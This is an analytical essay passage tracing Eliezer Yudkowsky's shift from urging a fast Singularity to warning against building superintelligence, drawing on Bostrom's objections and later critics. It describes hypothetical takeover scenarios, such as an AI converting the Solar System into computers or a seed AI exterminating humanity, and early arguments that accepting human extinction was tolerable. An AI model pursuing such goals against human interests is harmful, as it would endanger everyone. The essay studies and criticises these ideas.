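The argument holds only if a self-justifying goal exists, intelligent minds would find it, and finding it would change what they want. Any of these three assumptions could be false.

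Defining such a goal doesn't show that there is one. Chains of reasons may simply end in things that people want for no further reason, and Yudkowsky had not found the Meaning of Life himself. In February 1999, Yudkowsky offered a way round the problem. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has real value. If none has, every action is worth zero, so for any two actions A and B

value of A − value of B = p × (the difference if some goal has value) + (1 − p) × 0

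As long as *p* isn't zero, its value doesn't affect which action ranks highest. An AI that starts with no goals can therefore act as if something is worth doing.

This reasoning holds within its limits, but it doesn't establish what is worth doing. For every possible goal that favours keeping humans alive, there is another that favours the opposite. Yudkowsky's example of something the AI could derive was "think about G", where G is the unknown goal, but this only means that the AI should keep looking. The calculation also gives no weight to a world in which nothing matters objectively, even though most people would still want to survive in it.

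*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) argues that minds would find the goal. Yudkowsky held that truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He reasoned that an arbitrary goal has to survive every redesign of the AI's mind because it won't come back once lost, whereas an AI that loses a justified goal can work it out again. He gave an 85 per cent chance that logical goals become certain to win at some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. But the argument assumes that there are moral truths to work out, and the best candidate he could suggest was the experience of pleasure.

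### Bostrom's objections

The best criticism came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, who criticized the link between discovery and motivation when he debated Yudkowsky on the list in February and March 1999. In *Re: Posthuman mind control* (Bostrom, 1999), he argued that people change their lesser values in light of more fundamental ones. He said they have nothing deeper by which to judge the fundamental values, so when those change, as they may at puberty, reasoning isn't the cause.

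Yudkowsky answered that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom thought the last had almost no content. He added that the values people profess often don't drive them; otherwise they would all willingly suffer torment and death for their principles. Two days later, Bostrom pointed out that belief in the healing power of crystals is a factual mistake, not a value, so giving it up is not a change of values. If Bostrom was right, a mind could learn what is objectively good and have no reason to do it.

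Yudkowsky also argued that an AI needs no initial goals, because its choices can follow from what it knows. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, so it requires a purpose. A military commander, for example, may feel no emotion but must still know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

As a practical measure, Bostrom suggested giving AIs respect for human rights as a fundamental value and letting them revise it once they were intelligent enough. This looks like a precaution with little downside. If the Powers were going to discover morality anyway, they would correct whatever the programmers had got wrong, and if they weren't, people would have some protection. Yudkowsky said he would accept it as the outcome of the debate, but he worried that conflicts between built-in goals and goals the AI had reasoned out itself might drive it insane.

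He illustrated the danger in *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) with two otherwise identical AIs, one with a fixed goal of maximising joy and one that derives its goals from its knowledge. When they redesign their own minds, the first may discard its goal as a leftover of the old design, while the second can reconstruct its goals from the reasons for them. He had realised only that day that an AI might drop its goal system early on, and said he had been "flat wrong" to expect otherwise.

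The example raises a real engineering problem, since a goal stored in one place might not survive a redesign. But it is poor evidence that an AI left to its own reasoning will turn out well, because Yudkowsky's version also had precautions, such as "Don't harm humans", that its programmers had to supply.

### Speed without a promise of survival

By the time of this debate, Yudkowsky had stopped promising that humans would survive. In "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", posted on 7 September 1998, he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. They might do it simply for efficiency. He was prepared for his only reward to be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race.

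In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky explained that he had predicted ethical Powers without "the faintest idea" of what "ethical" meant. He now thought that if the Powers needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". If they did value humans, they might or might not upgrade them by force. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of whether the Powers would need atoms, value humans or force upgrades on them, and had no idea of the answers.

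In the September post he wrote that his commitment to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent, and he called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". He reasoned that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off.

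This is at most an argument for having a Singularity at some point. If the risk of extinction were 90 per cent and a delay could cut it to 80, the delay would double humanity's chance of survival. Yudkowsky could ignore this only by assuming, as he had in his reply to Freeman, that waiting improves nothing. His concern for the people dying every day was also now hard to reconcile with his willingness to risk everyone's life. The post relies instead on the value of "giving birth to something greater", whether or not humans live to see it. The *Principles* go further and say that even a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal all humans could share.

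### The first design for a seed AI

Later the same day in September, Yudkowsky released a half-finished technical work, which he announced in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The work described his plans for a seed AI, a program that would understand and improve its own design. Less than two years earlier, in December 1996, he had put AI last on his list of priorities because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. He had expected to enhance human intelligence first.

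Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity Analysis* in response to Max More, a leading Extropian who expected human-level AI but doubted that a rapid jump beyond it would follow. The paper presents an early version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves by increasing its efficiency, the amount of intelligence it gets out of its hardware. Progress stalls if the gains shrink at each step, but above what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point" they sustain themselves, as in his later reactor comparison.

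Yudkowsky expected an AI to stall before it reached human level, at the point where it had to understand its own overall architecture, and then to quickly surpass humans. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had stalled because it couldn't program itself to deal with new subjects. Yudkowsky conceded that More might be right, since humans all have roughly the same intelligence and might have reached a universal limit. But people don't wire their own brains, so their similar intelligence is little evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. Even if an AI got stuck near human level, he thought it would break through within ten years. He called his view of the bottlenecks a guess, and nobody had a working seed AI to test it on.

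The design turned his theory of ethics into a "Prime Directive" never to allow "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. The writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to treat this uncertainty as permission to add whatever coercions people liked. When another list member proposed long-term self-interest as a guiding rule, Yudkowsky objected that anything an AI couldn't think up by pure logic was a coercion. This made the design riskier than Bostrom's, because if logic didn't lead the AI to care about people, it would have no fundamental value that made it care.

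### The race against nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published the *Principles* and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The *Principles* were for a community he had begun to organise the year before with a mailing list. *LIST: Singularitarians* describes the list as a place where members would pool their time, brains, influence and money (Yudkowsky, 1999). "Singularitarian" had previously meant someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who considers greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works to create it.

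The *Plan* defines success for Singularitarians as the existence of at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". It defines failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. Yudkowsky added that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But by these definitions, it would not be a complete failure if an AI killed everyone and carried on by itself.

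Yudkowsky based his timetable on when he expected each technology to arrive if nobody intervened. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, in 2040, and he gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010. He expected the military use of nanotechnology to lead to a war that could wipe out humanity, so he thought AI had to come first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought uploading was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology. AI was easier to speed up with money and people, and he thought the world was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

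His evidence for the deadline was thin. He based the date on experts' guesses, including Drexler's forecast of 2015, and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He admitted he found it hard to picture how the war would start or what stages the technology would go through. His main argument was that nanotechnological weapons lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. He gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but nobody had built it by 2020, so there was more time than he thought.

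Slowing nanotechnology was another way to win the race, but the *Principles* reject it. A ban in the democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, and a law against nanotechnology would soon grow into a law against AI. Technologists who feared different inventions would waste their efforts sabotaging one another. Yudkowsky also couldn't rule out that AI hardware would need nanotechnology. These are serious objections to a ban, but they don't show that rushing AI is safe. On that question, he argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that intelligence at least "can have conscience".

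The *Plan* set out to bring AI forward by ten years or more. Volunteers would help build an open-source AI architecture, companies would use it to cut the cost of writing software, and the resulting industry would speed up work on a seed AI. Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years. If nanotechnology came first, he suggested survival stations in space, or a seed AI designed in advance for the much faster computers nanotechnology would make possible.

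### The Singularity Institute

The *Plan* called for a non-profit to fund the work. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. By September he had marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete. He now believed that a small private team could build a seed AI without help from an industry or open-source volunteers.

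Accounts of the founding purpose differ slightly. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on its history page that the goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its tax forms, quoted by Timelines, give the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That wording may not show what the founders had in mind in July, because a return for 2000 would normally have been filed the following year, by which time Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI. His own answer that September supports the history page. When asked on the list about the Institute's purpose, he replied, in a message that Atkins quoted, "We're here to build the superintelligence", and added that time was valuable.

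In October, another message from Atkins quoted someone's calculation that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, every ten dollars given to it would save six lives. At 150,000 deaths a day, that is 600,000 lives for about a million dollars. A list member who signed herself "samantha" hoped this was a joke. She wrote that billions of lives were at stake, and that it was not at all clear the Singularity would save them rather than destroy them.

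## How Yudkowsky came to reject the case for haste

Yudkowsky later said that he began to have doubts in 2000, the year the Institute opened. His blog posts from September and October 2008, now known as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, describe how those doubts grew. The posts are the main evidence for why he changed his mind, but he was recalling events from six to twelve years earlier. He was also trying to persuade other AI researchers not to repeat his mistakes, and a story of error and awakening suited that purpose. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year", and that he couldn't stand reading his old writing. Much of that writing survives, and it supports parts of his story and contradicts others.

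### An old plan with a new reason

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky traced his haste to his childhood. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see arguments about technology as a contest between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. Anyone who mentioned risks seemed to him to want either easy applause or an excuse to regulate. He still thought in 2008 that caution had often led to more deaths than it prevented, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000. He wrote that his mistake was to think that avoiding everything the other side did would make him right.

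Yudkowsky recalled that his view first began to shift in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake, where before he had thought only of individual lives. But he didn't rethink his plans. He decided to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He described this as what he had been "originally planning to do", but for a different reason.

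The letters from 1996 don't quite fit this account. Yudkowsky had already told Freeman that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2035, it never would, which implies that he thought something might cut the future short. And AI was last on his list of priorities that December. So he seems to have had the fear earlier than he remembered, and to have decided to put AI first later than he remembered.

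### A morality in reserve

*Raised in Technophilia* explains why Yudkowsky was in a hurry, and *My Childhood Death Spiral* explains why he expected a good result. He recalled that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so when someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as denying what intelligence could do. He concluded that superintelligence must imply "supermorality".

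In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with his earlier argument that worlds where nothing matters can be ignored when deciding what to do. He attributed the argument to "Eliezer1997", although he was still presenting it to the Extropians in February 1999. He had treated utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, as a substance with a natural zero. But only differences between outcomes affect a choice, so a world where everything is worth 100 cancels out just as well as one where everything is worth nothing. He had also assumed that a reason that could motivate any mind at all would be what people mean by "right".

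The doubt that eventually undid the argument was a small one. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky wrote that in 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. In the notation of his 1999 argument, where *p* is the probability that some goal has real value, this changes the last term:

value of A − value of B = p × (the difference if some goal has value) + (1 − p) × (the difference to people's own preferences)

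He had previously set that term to zero. Any other value can decide the matter, because nobody knows whether the unknown goal in the first term favours human survival or extinction.

On Yudkowsky's old premises, nothing would make it right to respect those preferences. But people who held them would have a reason to back a rival project. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had a meaning. So Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a "backup" morality.

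Yudkowsky described this as an idea that simply came to him. He didn't mention that Bostrom had urged something very similar on him early in 1999, or that he had said he would accept it. The change in 2000 was probably that he began working on the problem in detail. He thought the work mattered more than his reasons for starting it, because it forced him to think about morality as something a programmer would have to specify.

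### Friendly AI, still in a hurry

The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design that the Institute launched on 15 June 2001. It defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because it would eventually fail. He also assumed that people could not restrain the AI by force. In 1996 he was content to leave the ethics of the Powers until after the Singularity, but he now wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences.

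He considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and kills everyone by turning the whole Solar System into computers to do it. He argued that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI is behaving badly. If an AI fully understood the complicated judgement behind that reaction, its designers might not have to compromise. He hoped for an AI that would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. This hope kept some of his old trust that a sufficiently good mind would correct its makers, but now the makers first had to give it a reason to want to.

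Yudkowsky still wanted to move quickly after he began working on safety. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He still wanted the Institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money, and he kept repeating his arguments against banning technologies. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* supports this last recollection, marking both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign. He wrote that because he raised the probability that he had been wrong only gradually, he could repair the case for his plan at each step instead of abandoning it.

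Two other statements in that post are less accurate. Yudkowsky gave his 2001 self some credit for dropping the open-source project once he had admitted that AI could be dangerous. But he had dropped it by September 2000, because he thought a small team could manage without volunteers. He also wrote that his strategy from 1996 to 2000 assumed that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But he knew of the danger and didn't count it as a reason to wait. In September 1998 he had told the Extropians that the Powers might take everyone apart for atoms.

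### Intelligence that does not supply goals

Yudkowsky dated the decisive change to 2002. He had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and had come to see blind selection as the opposite of intelligence, which can look ahead. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen without any thinking. Comparing all three, he arrived at the idea of an "optimization process", which he defined in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

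He described an AI of this kind as a model that connects actions to outcomes, together with a utility function that ranks the outcomes. In standard notation, it picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the AI takes the action, and U(o) is how highly the AI ranks it. Greater intelligence means better estimates of *P* and a better search through the possible actions. It doesn't change *U*. If the AI learns what people value, it can predict them more accurately, but it will act on their values only if *U* already gives those values weight.

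This shows only that a superintelligence *could* have any goal. To conclude that it would probably have a bad one, Yudkowsky needed a further premise, which he gave in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He argued that very few of the possible designs would turn out well, so an AI whose makers haven't solved the problem will almost certainly turn out badly. He also came to argue that such an AI wouldn't correct itself later, because a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. In 1999 he had worried instead that an AI would throw away a fixed goal when it redesigned its mind.

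When he applied this to his own design from the 1990s, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. An AI whose only instruction is to look for an unknown goal would collect whatever is useful for *any* goal, and if there was none to find, it would never use those tools. In 1998 Yudkowsky had been willing to accept human extinction because he thought it would lead to something greater, but he now saw that it might produce nothing of value to anyone.

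A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds become maximisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers, but stood by the insight. Roko's objection weakens the claim that an AI would keep its goals, but it doesn't support the hope of 1996, because a mind without a fixed utility function also has no obvious reason to pick up human values as it gets smarter. The small target is a weaker point in the argument. Goals picked at random would nearly always be bad for people, but developers don't pick them at random, and only experiments can show how close they can get to the target by design or training.

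### The decision to stop

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw all this in late 2002 and knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". The date is uncertain, because a summary of the series puts the final change in 2003, and a commenter who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. The commenter, who recalled being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, may have been thinking of the turn to Friendly AI, which was certainly complete by June 2001, rather than the decision to stop. Another reader quoted back to Yudkowsky a message dated 9 December 2002 in which he was still writing that "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

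He later put a notice on his website calling everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which is consistent with a break around the end of 2002. The notice covers *Creating Friendly AI* as well as the case for haste, so he rejected his first solution along with the view that none was needed.

His new rule was not to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe. He wrote that there may be excellent arguments for stepping on a piece of ground, but they don't affect whether it contains a landmine. In the earlier model of delay, he had treated *q*, the chance that an attempt turns out well, as something preparation couldn't improve. He now thought *q* was close to zero until somebody had solved the problem. Suppose that *q* is 1 per cent today and that ten years of research would raise it to 10 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent each year, waiting those ten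 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that waiting was risky too. He argued that researchers who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. In the model, the threat of a rival makes the yearly risk much higher. With the same figures for *q*, waiting ten years stops being worthwhile once the chance that a rival builds a badly designed AI first exceeds about one in five each year. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in getting there faster with a plan that didn't lead to a good outcome. That is right if *q* is zero, but there is a point in hurrying if *q* is merely low and everyone else's is lower. Yudkowsky told Legg that a safe design was not a module to be added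 later, and that nobody could see what the problem required while watching their rivals.

Yudkowsky had given up haste but still wanted to build superintelligence. In the same post, he said he intended to build an artificial general intelligence and was trying to find out how.

### From building it later to stopping everyone

By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superintelligence. That September he and Nate Soares, the president of the Institute, now called MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI described as an attempt to warn the widest possible audience. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times, begins with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill him. The profile says Yudkowsky had warned people against building powerful AI for two decades. This overstates his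 consistency, because in 2008 he still intended to build such an AI himself.

Yudkowsky kept two premises of the 1996 essay after he rejected its case for haste. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he wrote that he still saw intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds", though he no longer assumed that a superintelligence could travel faster than light. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from late 2008, he still expected an AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself and would then become vastly more capable. These beliefs had once made superintelligence look like the quickest way to end suffering and death. Once he stopped expecting a superintelligence to have good values by default, they became reasons for alarm, because people would have little time to correct a mistake in a very powerful AI that improves quickly.

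### Failed forecasts and a continuing aim

Some critics think Yudkowsky changed less than this suggests. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, portrays him as having wrongly predicted the end of the world for decades. Torres writes that Yudkowsky announced in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021 and "quickly updated this to 2025". That order is probably backwards, because the 2025 date comes from his letter of November 1996 and the 2021 date seems to come from a later revision of the essay. The original essay may have said 2035.

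Torres also writes that Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, but Yudkowsky gave only even odds that it would *arrive* by about then. The general charge still holds, because he gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2020, and it did not. Torres quotes another failed forecast, from the early 2000s, that the Institute would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

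Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of still wanting superintelligence and a posthuman future, and of hiding this from readers of their book. There is good evidence that they do want this future. In a 2024 report, MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". In a conversation that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun. He had entertained a similar trade in the *Principles* of 2000. He now insists that the successors must have lives worth living, whereas in 1998 he trusted them to find out for themselves what was worthwhile.

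But Torres goes too far in concluding that the two men don't care whether the human species survives. Yudkowsky was answering a hypothetical question, and he added that people don't face that choice. MIRI also said that it wanted such systems built "only once we know how to do so safely", so it was not repeating the early case for haste. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their practical disagreement is about whether a superintelligence can be controlled at all. Torres thinks it can't, and therefore wants a permanent ban.

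Yudkowsky's serious early mistakes raise the question of how much to trust his later thinking. In a comment on the 2008 post, a reader named Cormac asked him how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. In Yudkowsky's favour, he publicly disowned the errors and explained them. Changing his mind also meant giving up a plan he had built his life around, and he believed that admitting he wasn't ready to write code lowered his standing among AI researchers.

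His confidence is harder to defend. In 1996 he was more certain that the Powers would be ethical than that the sun would rise. A well-calibrated person is wrong about only one in 200 of the claims they hold with 99.5 per cent confidence, and Yudkowsky was wrong about the claim on which his whole case depended. His belief in a fast takeoff has lasted longer. But Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that it was unreasonable to be very confident in a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s, because supporters of the idea hadn't yet addressed many possible counterarguments.

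None of this counts against the argument that intelligence doesn't supply good goals. Bostrom made the argument's central point in 1999, when Yudkowsky was arguing the other side. Readers can judge it without trusting either of them, unlike a figure such as 99.5 per cent, which depends on Yudkowsky's judgement of how hard the problem is.
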